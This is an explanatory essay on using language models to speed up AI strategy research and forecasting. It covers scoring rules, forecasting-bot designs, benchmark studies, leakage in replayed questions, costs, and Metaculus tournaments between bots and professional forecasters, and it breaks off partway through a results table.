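# Using current language models to speed up AI strategy research and forecasting

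## What AI strategy research needs, and how forecasts are scored

AI strategy research is the study of what people and institutions should do about advanced artificial intelligence, including which risks, policies and interventions deserve effort, and when. Convergence Analysis, a group that works on reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), defines strategy research generally as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". AI Impacts' *Framing AI strategy* instead starts with the actors, such as AI laboratories, states and suppliers of computing power, and looks for good actions they could take. The field is small. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, guesses in its guide *Macrostrategy research* that only dozens of people work specifically on the broadest strategic questions about AI.

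AI strategy researchers typically ask questions such as whether an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development would hold if it included inspections to verify it, how soon AI systems will automate AI research, and which of several safety programmes a funder should back this year. Nobody can look up the answers, and researchers often cannot check their conclusions against events. 80,000 Hours warns newcomers about this difficulty.

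Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can search, summarise and estimate at little cost, and some researchers hope to use them to do strategy work faster. It is still unclear whether this would make the work worse. Forecasting is the easiest part of the work to grade, because forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened.

### The steps of a project

Here is how a project on the US–China question might run, with the help that language models could give at each step.

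| Step | On the US–China question | Help on offer from language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frame the question | Decide what counts as "slowing" and as "holding", and over how many years | Listing definitions, actors and options |
| Find and read sources | Arms-control history, chip supply, inspection methods | Searching, summarising, drafting a sourced review |
| Estimate | Probabilities of cheating, detection and withdrawal | Forecasting |
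| Explore scenarios | A hidden data centre comes to light; a new government takes office | Writing storylines, playing the governments |
| Check | Trace claims to their sources, hunt for what is missing | Criticising drafts |
| Write | A memo that an official will finish | Drafting and editing |
| Persuade colleagues | Meetings, objections, revisions | Little beyond rehearsing the objections |

Convergence Analysis divides the work differently, into mapping the possible interventions and consequences, combining interventions into strategies, modelling what those strategies would cause, and choosing between them. One contributor, replying to comments on the post, suspected that causal modelling is the hardest of these, and added that people who have mapped part of a space easily overestimate how much of it they have covered. A language model's list of options can likewise look complete when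 it isn't.

Language models are still appealing at the mapping stage because there can be far too much to work through comfortably by hand. BlueDot's *AI safety needs better field-level coordination* expands about five major risks into some 25 scenarios, 125 steps and potentially thousands of interventions. The post describes language models as "okay" at a first pass, with enough nudging, but reports difficulty getting perfect output on the interventions.

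A single row of the table covers several tasks. The blog post *LLM-Assisted Lit Review Workflow* (2026) divides "conducting a literature review" into ten tasks, including finding the relevant topics, locating the papers, downloading them, cleaning the text and drawing usable conclusions, and different models do well at different ones. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) advise automating tasks that recur often, that models can do, and that have clear inputs and outputs. Summarising a paper fits that description, but the total time saved is limited by tasks that don't, such as persuading a sceptical colleague. If reading takes four weeks of a ten-week project and a model cuts that to a tenth, the project still takes 6.4 weeks.

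### Cruxes, short timelines and late answers

A crux is a question whose answer would change what a person believes or does about a larger disputed question. Suppose two advisers disagree about whether a funder should pay for work on treaty verification. One thinks inspectors would miss a hidden data centre for years, and the other thinks they would find it within months. If each would switch sides on learning that the other was right about detection, detection is their crux, and a month of research on it would be more useful than a month on the general history of treaties. A question is not a crux, even if it is interesting, when no answer to it would change either adviser's position.

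The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. If the funder commits the money in December, an excellent report in March cannot improve that decision. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for the expected gain from answering a question before making a decision. Timing matters more on the view that timelines are short, meaning that AI able to transform the world may arrive within a few years, because many large decisions then fall due soon and close together. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that when AI advances quickly, systems can become much more capable within a few months, and a delay of that length can determine whether a protective tool arrives before or after the danger it addresses. A study of last year's systems may therefore describe a situation that no longer exists.

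80,000 Hours considers the opposite policy of leaving the hard questions until better AI tools can help with them. It grants that the work may get easier, but thinks it unwise to rely on automating it soon, because AI abilities develop unevenly.

### Scoring a single forecast

The most common measure of a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the mean over many questions.

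Forecasters get the best expected score under this rule by reporting their honest probability, a property statisticians call "proper". If the true chance is 80%, saying 80% gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while saying 90% or 70% gives a worse 0.17. Some plausible alternatives are not proper. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting platform Metaculus gives the example of a rule that awards the probability placed on whatever happened. When forecasting the chance of rolling a six, the honest answer of 17% earns 0.72 on average under that rule, while an insincere 5% earns 0.80.

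Squared probabilities mean little to most readers, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench, now reports a rescaled version. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

Someone who says 50% to every question has a Brier score of 0.25. The square root is 0.5, so the Brier Index is 50. A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 100, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 0. The Index is not the percentage of correct answers, so a forecaster who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't scores only 51, despite being on the right side of 50% each time.

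Kučinskas and colleagues at first claimed that the Index was proper too, but withdrew the claim after readers objected. The Index favours extreme answers when there is only one question, but the distortion is very small with ten independent questions, and ForecastBench grades each model on hundreds.

### Scoring against other forecasters

A Brier score depends on how hard the questions were. Metaculus accounts for difficulty by comparing forecasters on the same questions. It starts with each forecaster's log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability they placed on what actually happened. The peer score is the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. If three people give an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 50%, and it happens, their peer scores are about +37.9, −5.3 and −32.6. Peer scores on a question always sum to zero.

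A head-to-head score is the same calculation with only two forecasters or teams. If a team of bots says 70% and a team of professionals says 80%, the bots score about −13 if the event happens and about +41 if it does not. Zero means equal accuracy. The log score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Moving from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the log score if the forecaster is right and subtracts 2.3 if they are wrong, so one question can swing a short contest. A peer score also doesn't measure absolute accuracy, because a mediocre forecaster can score well against weak ones.

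Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that forecasters can game even a proper scoring rule, because honesty gives the best average score but not always the best chance of ranking first. For example, a set of questions about American politics might all depend on one presidential election with even odds. A bot that bets everything on one candidate then has about a 50% chance of ranking first, far better than an honest bot's chance, although its average score is worse.

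### Calibration and refinement

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In the worked example in *Brier score composition a mini tutorial* (2015), a forecaster of Australian interest rates gave no change an average probability of about 71% in one group of months, and the central bank left rates unchanged in all of them. Those probabilities were too low, but the whole example has only seven forecasts, so it does little more than illustrate the arithmetic.

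Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Suppose it rains in London on 30% of days. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The blog A Smart Bear describes such a forecaster as not forecasting at all. She lacks refinement, the ability to give different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not. Her Brier score is 0.21. A rival who says 10% on half the days and 50% on the other half, and is right about those rates, is equally well calibrated but gets a better score of 0.17. The 0.04 difference comes entirely from separating the days when rain is more likely from those when it is less likely.

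Metaculus reports that 80% of the yes-or-no questions in its bot tournament of mid-2025 resolved No. Anyone who answered 20% to all of them would have scored 0.16, a Brier Index of 60, without reading the questions. Answering 50% to every question gives an index of 50, so a score in the fifties or low sixties may reflect only the knowledge that most questions resolve No. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes in its description of ForecastBench that the benchmark corrects for the difficulty of its questions. ForecastBench scores are therefore safer to compare than raw ones.

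In strategy work, refinement is harder to get than calibration. A strategist seldom has many similar cases to average over, and wants to know whether a particular agreement, under particular governments, is more likely to hold than most.

### What each kind of test can show

Live questions are the best test of forecasting skill because forecasters answer before anyone knows the outcome, so no answer can leak. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard but note that results take months or years to arrive. This delay favors questions that resolve soon. In Metaculus's tournament of early 2026, a typical question was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Success on such questions is evidence of skill at forecasting near-term, well-defined events, but only indirect evidence of skill at answering questions about a treaty that nobody has signed.

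Pastcasting avoids the wait by using questions that have already resolved and giving the forecaster only the information available beforehand. It is quick enough to compare many versions of a system in a day. Its problem is leakage, which makes the test measure memory. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) identifies two routes: the model's search turns up a report written after the event, or the model saw the outcome in training. Even the choice of questions can give answers away. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a model asked in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 could work out that the answer must be no, because the question had already resolved and a yes could not have resolved before 2026. *FinForesight* (2026), a benchmark for financial forecasting, treats it as unsettled whether even controlled replays reliably match live performance in its field.

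Researchers can use simulated worlds to grade questions about what would happen if one thing were different, which real history can't settle because it runs only once. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) use Freeciv, a strategy game about competing civilisations. They copy a saved game, change one thing, such as a country's form of government, and run it on to see what follows. The weakness is that results from the game may not hold in the real world, and *CivWorldBench* (2026), another benchmark built on Freeciv, explicitly warns that good scores do not validate policy recommendations for human societies.

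Experiments with people test whether a researcher works better with a model than without one. The experimenter gives the model to a random half of the participants and compares the two groups' accuracy or time. A bot that forecasts well alone can still fail to help a user who ignores it or trusts it when it is wrong. The result holds for the model and task tested, and newer models may have replaced that model by the time anyone reads the paper.

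### Forethought's three proposed tools

Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very rapid AI progress, has published the fullest statement of what people hope for. Its *Design sketches* (2026) proposes three tools.

Forecasts on demand ("ambient superforecasting") would work like a web search. The name comes from superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. A user would type a vague question, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The tool would turn it into several precise questions, look up comparable past cases, search for news, and return probabilities with a note on how the precise questions may differ from what the user meant. Forethought thinks a basic version is already feasible and rates current systems as comparable to strong human forecasters, a claim that live tournaments can test. It also concedes that models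 often fail to detect when a question is unlike anything they have encountered, and that some of the most important questions are of this kind.

Scenario planning is slow and costly, and language models could let researchers do it on demand. QUT's *Outsmarting uncertainty*, an Australian university's page promoting AI for this purpose, says conventional scenario planning often takes 12 to 18 months. In Forethought's version, models play the main actors and another model, the game master, judges what their decisions lead to. The system repeats the story hundreds of times and looks for turning points. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and any bias in the game master affects every run. Commenting on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, a shorter announcement of the same ideas, a reader with experience of foresight work objected that much of the benefit comes from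 getting decision-makers in a room to think about the future, which is lost if a machine hands them four finished options. The objection seems right when the aim is to train or align a group, but it has less force for a lone researcher who would otherwise explore no scenarios.

Automated open-source intelligence would use public information to analyse current events. A reader could click on a news story about a laboratory's change of policy and get a page on the likely incentives behind it, drawn from a database of organisations and people. Forethought itself has considerable doubts about this, because the facts that matter most are often private and plausible theories are much easier to produce than correct ones.

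Forethought guesses that the three tools would do more good than harm, but thinks this judgement is worth revisiting because schemers could use the tools too and the richest users could buy the best foresight. It also worries that people will trust the tools too much. To address this, it proposes that developers track and publish what each system does well and badly.

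## How AI forecasting systems work, and what replayed questions show about each part

A forecasting bot is a program that uses one or more language models to research a question and return a probability. These bots are an early form of Forethought's forecasts on demand. In early 2026, 173 of them entered a Metaculus tournament. Many use the same few models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so bots differ mainly in their scaffolds, the code that directs a model's searches, prompts and repeated runs and combines the answers.

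### One question through a bot

FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, tested several AI agents on replayed questions from October 2025. One question was whether ASUU, the union of Nigeria's university lecturers, would call a nationwide strike of at least seven days before the end of the year. The lecturers had started a two-week "warning strike" on 13 October, but the question's rules excluded any strike that began before 15 October. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) includes the log of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

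The agent first restated the question's resolution criteria. It ran three broad searches, then narrower ones about what would follow the warning strike, and opened articles from Nigerian news sites. Partway through, it concluded that the answer was already Yes because the current strike had lasted more than seven days. Two steps later, it corrected this because the question excluded the current strike, and turned to whether the union would call a new one. It read that many branches had voted to continue, weighed the evidence on each side, and answered 72%.

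Some bots first break a question into sub-questions, which here might include how often the union's warning strikes have led to longer ones. Bots also have to filter what they find. A typical agent in the FutureSearch study sees 50 to 300 search snippets but reads only 5 to 20 pages in full, so it does much of its filtering when it chooses which results to open.

Metaculus's own bots do the research and the forecasting in separate steps. A search service collects news, and a model then makes a forecast from a prompt of about 30 lines, which Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* prints in full. The prompt gives the model the role of a professional forecaster at a job interview, along with the question, its background, the resolution criteria, the news summary and the date. Before answering, the model has to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that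 leads to No and one that leads to Yes. It also states that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. The bot runs the model five times and submits an aggregate of the answers.

GreeneiBot2, which won the early-2026 tournament, does much more research. According to its maker, it runs several news and web-research services in parallel, along with assistants that take screenshots of the pages that will be used to resolve the question. It then makes a forecast, checks that the answer follows the platform's rules, and combines the results of several runs. Metaculus reports this description but doesn't claim that any part of it explains the win.

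Aggregation works for a mathematical reason. If several forecasts *p*ᵢ have the mean *p̄*, and the outcome is *y*, then

(*p̄* − *y*)² = mean of (*p*ᵢ − *y*)² − mean of (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)².

The left side, the Brier score of the averaged forecast, equals the average score of the individual forecasts minus their spread. Suppose two runs give 60% and 80% to an event that happens. They score 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while the combined forecast of 70% scores 0.09. Averaging doesn't improve the score when all the runs agree, so some makers mix models that tend to make different mistakes. The best open-source entry, nostreambot, includes xAI's Grok for this reason. The formula guarantees only that the averaged forecast scores at least as well as its members do on average, so a weak member can still make the group's score worse than its best member's. When Metaculus combined the top bots, teams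 of two to ten performed about equally well, and larger teams did worse.

The last step in many bots is recalibration, which corrects systematic underconfidence or overconfidence. The usual method, Platt scaling, multiplies a forecast's log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by one constant and adds another. Multiplying by 1.5 and adding nothing turns 70% into 78%. Both constants are fitted to resolved questions, so the correction can help only if the bot keeps making the same kind of error. Metaculus (2026), in a synthesis of eleven of its own analyses, reports that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. But in *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers*, one entrant describes trying two such corrections and removing both because they made calibration worse.

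### What bot makers report

Metaculus surveys the bot makers after each tournament and compares their answers with their scores. Its autumn 2025 analysis covered 39 makers and found several promising habits. Winners averaged 1.75 research sources, compared with 1.00 for non-winners, and about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7. The 15 best spent roughly $1.40 per question, while the lower half of the winners spent $0.50.

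Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* repeated the exercise in spring 2026, and most of the autumn pattern did not recur. The table gives each habit's correlation with a bot's score, where +1 is a perfect positive correlation and 0 is no correlation.

| Habit | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using more research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Capping forecasts at a maximum and minimum | +0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
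| Calculating base rates explicitly | +0.38 (winners only) | +0.02 |
| Spending more hours on development | +0.08 | +0.32 |

None of the 33 features in the spring survey was statistically significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. Four passed the usual 5% threshold before the correction, and chance alone would produce one or two. The strongest was using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for the final forecast, at +0.42. The sample is also skewed, because prize winners have to answer the survey and other entrants don't. I would not copy any habit based on these surveys, although the association with doing more research has the same sign in both.

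Metaculus has firmer evidence from running its own bots with a fixed prompt and changing one component at a time. It compared eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned, and the bot that reasoned more scored higher in all eight. The gap was large with GPT-5.1, at 11.3 peer-score points per question against 4.6. Changing the search provider made no clear difference across eleven bots that shared a model.

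Metaculus also estimates that good scaffolding improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In autumn 2025, the top five bots with elaborate scaffolds beat a simple bot using a comparable model by 5 to 11 points a question. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so that lead equals roughly 6 to 12 months of progress. The estimate probably overstates the benefit of scaffolding in general, because it uses the five most successful scaffolds from a large field, and some of their lead will have been luck. But the simple bot already searched the news and combined five forecasts, so the estimate leaves out whatever those steps contribute.

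Scaffolds seem to matter more than they used to. A bot with one search, a simple prompt and five forecasts finished second on Metaculus in the second quarter of 2025, but the best bot of that kind finished 18th in spring 2026. Reliability also matters. The bot nostreambot lost 80 points on one question because of a unit error, and about 150 more by missing ten questions.

### Bench to the Future 2

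Tournaments seldom show why one bot beats another, because each maker changes many things at once. FutureSearch built Bench to the Future 2 to test the parts separately. It has 1,417 questions, mostly about policy, economics, diplomacy and court cases, which FutureSearch posed in October 2025 and which resolved by the end of December. FutureSearch saved about 10,100 web pages for each question before anyone knew the answer. Agents search this frozen collection instead of the live web, so researchers can repeat the same test.

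Liptay and colleagues gave four agents a short prompt with no advice on forecasting. Each agent could run up to ten rounds of searches and page reads, which typically took five or six minutes. In a separate test, the four models could not search, but received research summaries that another system had gathered from the live web. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Model | Brier score, own research | Brier score, supplied research | Cost per question, own research |
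| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 | $0.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 | $0.24 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.163 | $0.14 |

The paper's figures imply that forecasting the overall rate of Yes answers for every question would have scored about 0.20. Opus's error was about a third lower. Grok's agent had the worst score but the best calibration. Its probabilities most closely matched how often events happened, but they did the least to separate questions that resolved Yes from those that resolved No.

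Opus seems to owe its lead to its research. It was clearly the best of the four when it searched for itself, but Gemini did better when all four worked from the same summaries. Liptay and colleagues write that the agents did significantly worse with the supplied research, but in their results only Opus got much worse, and Gemini and Grok did very slightly better. A longer prompt with forecasting tips improved Gemini's score on the supplied research from 0.141 to 0.129, but left Opus at 0.131 when it searched for itself. So even with a strategist's good folder of sources, a model may not forecast better than it would from its own searches. The study did not test giving an agent both supplied research and its own searches.

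A plain average of four forecasts beat each individual agent. The four appear to be two runs of Opus and one each of Gemini and GPT-5.4. On the 1,367 questions in this comparison, Opus scored 0.130, the average scored 0.125, and FutureSearch's best system scored 0.119 at $1.68 a question. Nearly half of the improvement over Opus came from averaging, which anyone could copy. The four runs together cost about $1.64 a question, so this isn't much cheaper than FutureSearch's system. FutureSearch lists several techniques for getting the rest of the improvement: averaging repeated runs, showing the system forecasts on related questions, recalibrating, asking about a longer period first, and correcting biases in the written reasoning. It doesn't report how much each one contributes.

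A gain of 0.010 is the same as being ten percentage points closer to the truth on every question, so these differences are worth having. But repeated runs of one agent often share a mistake. Liptay and colleagues ran the Opus agent eight times on each of 200 questions chosen for their difficulty. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%, so their average was too. Some of those forecasts may still have been reasonable, since events with a 20% chance do happen.

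The paper declares no competing interests, although its authors work for FutureSearch, which sells forecasts and whose own system came first. They acknowledge that the system may be overfitted to these questions. The ranking of the four rival models is easier to trust because FutureSearch has less to gain from it.

### Why the agent misjudged the strike

No qualifying strike took place. On 22 October the union suspended its warning strike and gave the government a month. In December the two sides signed their first new agreement since 2009, with a 40% pay rise. The Opus agent had forecast a 72% chance of a qualifying strike on its first run, for a Brier score of 0.52, and 75% on a second run. FutureSearch's best system had forecast 30%, for a Brier score of 0.09.

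The Opus agent treated a bargaining position as a commitment, relying heavily on a threat by the union's president that the next strike "will be total and there will be no going back". At the same press conference, he had said that the union would meet after the warning strike to decide what to do. The agent recorded this in its notes but left it out of its final reasoning. The better system took into account that talks had made progress on five of the seven demands, that the union usually gives the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike, and that universities close for Christmas. The Opus agent gave little weight to the progress in the talks and never considered the other two points.

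The agent's final answer contained a sensible argument with quotations but no sign of the missing caveat, so finding the error required checking the log.

FutureSearch found this case by having expert forecasters review 130 of the Opus agent's worst results. About half were the questions where the agent scored worst, and the rest were those where it trailed the better system by the most. Comparing the agent with the better system guarded against hindsight, because that system had not known the outcomes either. The experts thought most of the 130 forecasts were good and found significant reasoning errors in only 24. They counted an error only if the agent repeated it on a second run.

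Some of the 24 errors concerned forecasting technique. The agent would argue that an extreme version of an event was unlikely and then lower its forecast for the milder version too, or it would trust a base rate after something had disrupted the process behind it. Sometimes it reached a good forecast and then replaced it with a more cautious one. In the other errors, the agent misjudged whether leaders would do what they had said or missed why they would want to. In one case it gave a 30% chance that Brazil's lower house would pass a long-delayed bill on recycling and waste. The house passed it 12 days before Brazil hosted the COP30 climate summit, where the government wanted an achievement to present. None of the agent's 17 searches mentioned the summit. A second run that found the summit gave a 35% chance.

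These failures matter for strategy research, where the answer to a question about a treaty often depends on whether a government means what it has announced. They may be overrepresented here, because the benchmark leans towards politics and policy. Since the experts looked only at poor results, they would have missed cases in which the agent was right for bad reasons.

The study also compared what the systems emphasised in their written reasoning. Asking in advance why a forecast might turn out wrong was among the three most prominent elements in 38% of the better system's rationales, compared with 10% of the Opus agent's. The difference may partly reflect the template FutureSearch imposed on its own system's rationales.

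### Training on resolved outcomes

Bot makers can also change the model by training it on questions whose answers are already known. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to write out examples of good reasoning, which helps in forecasting because good reasoning is hard to recognise even once the outcome is known.

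The difficulty is finding enough questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) generated them from about 248,000 news articles. One language model read each article and wrote up to three questions that the article answered, such as who would be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. Another model removed questions that the article did not clearly settle, chose the best of the rest, and rewrote any wording that gave away the answer. Of about 745,000 candidate questions, 52,183 remained.

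They avoided yes-or-no questions because a model with bad reasoning would still be right about half the time, and training would then reinforce the bad reasoning. Instead the model names an answer and states a probability *q* that the answer is correct. Part of its reward is

1 − (*q* − 1)² if the answer is right, and −*q*² if it is wrong.

A model that is 60% sure gets 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong. If a model states confidence *q* and its true chance of being right is *p*, its expected reward is 2*pq* − *q*². This is highest when *q* = *p*, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right, as with the ordinary Brier score. The expected reward is then *p*², so a model with a 5% chance of being right can expect only 0.0025 and has almost no incentive to search for a better answer. Chandak and colleagues found that this reward alone discouraged exploration on hard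 questions, while rewarding only correct answers damaged calibration, so they combined the two.

Their trained model has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On questions from May to August 2025, after its training period, it was competitive with much larger commercial models in accuracy and calibration. When the researchers skipped the step that removes giveaways from the questions, training made the model a worse forecaster, possibly because it learned to look for hints.

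Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published a similar result in 2026 with Mantic, a forecasting start-up. Metaculus reports that they trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on resolved questions and raised its score on replayed Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A forecaster that treats every outcome as equally likely scores zero. Mantic also found the trained model useful when combined with three commercial models, because it made different errors. These gains were measured on replayed questions, and Metaculus notes that Mantic's live results may not have used this model. Metaculus knows of no trained open model that has beaten the best commercial models of its time. So far, this kind of training looks like a way to get good forecasts more cheaply.

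### How the answer leaks into a replay

Training and testing on past events both depend on hiding the outcome, and an ordinary search engine with a date limit doesn't do this reliably. Paleka and colleagues point out that search rankings reflect what later became important and that publishers update old articles. A search limited to September can therefore return a September article with a paragraph added in November. For this reason, Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of news sites and gave their model nothing from the month before each question resolved.

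Asking a model to ignore what it learned in training doesn't work either. Metaculus cites a paper that measured a 52% gap in Brier score when researchers asked models to pretend not to know. An old test can therefore become useless for newer models. Claude Opus 4.7's training data ran to January 2026, and its forecasts appeared to draw on knowledge from after October 2025. As a result, about six months after its questions were written, Bench to the Future 2 could no longer test that model fairly.

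Paleka and colleagues show that pastcasting suffers not only from leakage but also from questions that are a skewed sample of the world. American politics is overrepresented on every large platform, as are cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket and sport on Kalshi. A good score on such a set is weaker evidence that a system can forecast questions about Nigerian trade unions or AI treaties.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) adds two criticisms of earlier benchmarks. Bench to the Future 2 uses live Google rankings to order the pages in its frozen collection, so a page that became important later can rise to the top. Hindcast, Ye and colleagues' replay of prediction markets, keeps only markets where Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won, which favours questions that its archive already answers.

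The FABench benchmark contains 287 questions, posed as of 1 July 2026. Agents can search an archive of pages captured before that date, the live web, or both. For the live web, a separate model reads each page without seeing the question and withholds the page if anything on it might be newer than 1 July. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. With this method, researchers don't have to collect pages for each question in advance, so they can build a new test whenever a new model makes the old one obsolete.

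Eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, took the test with and without search. Access to both sources raised every model's Brier Index, by 3.4 points on average. The archive alone, which cannot contain later pages, produced about four fifths of that gain, so leaked answers can't explain most of it. Models that read more gained more. Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, but it opened less than one page per question and improved by only 2.4 points. Kimi K3, an open model, was among those that read most and gained 5.8 points.

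The scores were still modest. Astra came first with an index of 58.4, where always forecasting 50% would score 50. On 76 questions, about a quarter of the total, the models on average did worse than a coin flip both with and without search. Search raised the average above a coin flip on 41 other questions and lowered it below on 11. In the logs that Wang and colleagues examined, models preferred a specific rumour to a newer official statement, followed forecasts that were all wrong in the same direction, or applied a fact about one case to another. Search helped little or did harm in geopolitics, the domain closest to strategy research, where the pages available beforehand are mostly commentary and rival predictions. Several models matched market prices on the 54 questions linked to Polymarket, but these are too few to conclude much from.

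These numbers cannot show whether models improved after Bench to the Future 2, because the two benchmarks use different questions. FABench's makers also wrote some of its questions with the outcomes visible. Most of the models came out after 1 July, and the makers infer that none of them could recall the answers, because the best scored only 55 without search. That score rules out recall of many outcomes, but not of a few.

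### Forecasts that contradict each other

Bots usually answer one question at a time, and their answers may be inconsistent. A bot might give a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and, in a separate run, a 45% chance of winning by at least five. These can't both be right, because every win by at least five points is also a win by at least one. A strategist would face the same problem when asking whether the United States and China will sign an AI agreement by 2028, whether they will sign one by 2030, and whether it will include inspections.

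In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), from MIT and an AI group at the investment firm Bridgewater, built a system to fix such contradictions. For each question, a language model writes a cluster of related ones: its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of narrower or broader versions. A forecaster built on GPT-5.1 answers them all separately. A smaller model then reads every answer and the reasoning behind it, and revises the probabilities together. Its training penalises inaccurate forecasts, contradictions and large departures from the original answers.

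On ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026, the system improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138, or about 9%, and reduced each kind of contradiction by 82% to 90%. No simpler method matched it on both measures. Adjusting the forecasts by arithmetic removed every contradiction but improved accuracy by only 3%. Averaging ten runs of the original forecaster improved accuracy by nearly 7% but left about half of the contradictions. Platt scaling made the forecasts slightly less accurate, which is another reason to doubt that recalibration always helps.

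Most of the gain in accuracy appears to come from the written reasoning. When the researchers hid it and showed the smaller model only the probabilities, the gain fell from 9% to under 3%. The reasoning may help because a run on one version of a question can turn up a fact that the other runs missed. Some of the gain could also come from pooling leaked facts, since the forecaster found its news through a commercial search service whose date filter may have let later information through.

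The method handles only strict logical relations within small clusters. For example, it can enforce that "signed by 2028" implies "signed by 2030". It has no rule for looser connections, such as how much a change of government should lower the odds of a treaty, and strategists often need answers to conditional questions of that kind.

### Cost and time

Scott Alexander tried the commercial version of such a system, FutureSearch's product, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He wanted to know whether a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections would succeed, and made the question precise by asking whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. After two minutes the product had started three sub-agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources, at a cost of $8. Its reasons were the more than 200 viruses that cause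 colds, the tight schedule, the small budget, and the likelihood that people would not bother with a daily spray against a mild illness.

Preseen, a competing product, forecast 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she interpreted the question's ambiguous wording. The agreement is reassuring, but it isn't evidence of accuracy, since nobody will know the answer until 2040 and all three could be making the same mistake. The test is better evidence about price and speed than about accuracy.

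A client who wants a forecast from human superforecasters has to find them, agree with them on exactly what the question means, and wait a few weeks. Alexander puts the price of a team at tens of thousands of dollars, while a bot can be much cheaper to run. *Deploying a Forecasting Bot*, a superforecaster's account of building his own bot, reports that running Metaculus's free template cost him about 11 cents a question.

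| Forecaster | Cost per question | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus's template bot | $0.11 | Not reported |
| Single agents in Bench to the Future 2 | $0.14 to $0.55 | 5 to 6 minutes |
| FutureSearch's best system in Bench to the Future 2 | $1.68 | Not reported |
| FutureSearch's product, on the colds question | $8 | 5 minutes |
| Team of human superforecasters (Alexander's estimate) | Tens of thousands of dollars | Weeks |

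The first three rows show what it costs to run a system, and the last two show what a customer pays, so the gap between $1.68 and $8 does not mean that the product does five times as much work. Even so, people cost at least a thousand times as much as machines, so using machines makes more questions worth asking. BlueDot's map of AI risks contains 125 steps, and no funder would hire a team of superforecasters for each one. At the Opus agent's rates, estimating probabilities for all 125 would cost about $70 and take half a day, even one at a time.

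A person would need much longer to turn each step into a question with a date and a clear test, or to read 125 logs for omissions like the one in the strike forecast.

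## Live tournaments against professional forecasters

Since 2024, Metaculus has published the results of five live matches in which bots and ten Pro forecasters answered the same questions. Metaculus chooses the Pros for their excellent records on the platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

### How a match works

In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus gave the bots a new question every two hours, day and night, and closed it after an hour and a half. About a third of the questions, mostly picked at random, also went to the Pros. They had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments. The bots answered during the last hour and a half of those three days, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from them.

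Metaculus then combined each side into a team, whose forecast on yes-or-no questions was the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team was the ten bots that had done best on the questions the Pros did not answer. Choosing them by their results on the shared questions would have favoured bots that had been lucky on those. Metaculus gave each question a head-to-head score, which is negative when the Pros did better.

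The Pros can use AI too, so the bots are competing against people with AI assistance, which is a higher standard than people without it. When the Pros seemed to be improving in 2025, Metaculus suggested better AI research tools as one possible reason, though the Pros it asked gave more credit to learning to work as a team.

### The gap from 2024 to 2026

| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question | 95% interval |
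| --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
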